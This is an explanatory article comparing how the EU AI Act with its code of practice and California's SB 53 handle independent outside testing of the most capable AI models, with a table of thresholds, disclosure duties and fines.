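The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to carry out and document adversarial testing, but lets them do it themselves. The duty to bring in outsiders comes from the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to help show they comply with the Act.

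Signatories agree to have qualified, independent outside evaluators test a model for each serious risk the code covers, in addition to their own tests. A developer can skip outside testing only if the model is about as safe as, or safer than, one that has already been through the code's process, or if the developer searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator. In the second case, it must treat the lack of outside testing as an additional source of uncertainty about the risk.

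The code counts evaluators as independent only if they do not depend on the developer for money, operations or management, and the developer does not control their conclusions. It also bars developers from storing or analysing evaluators' test conversations without permission, which makes it harder to train a model to pass a particular evaluator's tests.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires less. A large developer must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and its measures against them. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and state to what extent outside evaluators took part. A developer that used no outside evaluators could comply by saying so. The law does prohibit developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic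 risk.

| | EU AI Act and code of practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Main developers covered | those whose models took more than 10²⁵ calculations to train | those with a model above 10²⁶ calculations and annual revenue above $500 million |
| Outside testing | required of the code's signatories, with two exceptions | not required, but developers must disclose how they use it |
| Who receives the results | the EU's AI Office receives the evaluators' available reports | the public receives the developer's summary |
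| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |

Under both the EU's and California's rules, the developer normally chooses the evaluator and decides whether to release the model. In the EU, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and the European Commission can restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. In California, the attorney general can seek a fine if a developer breaks its published framework, but SB 53 gives no official the power to approve a model before release.
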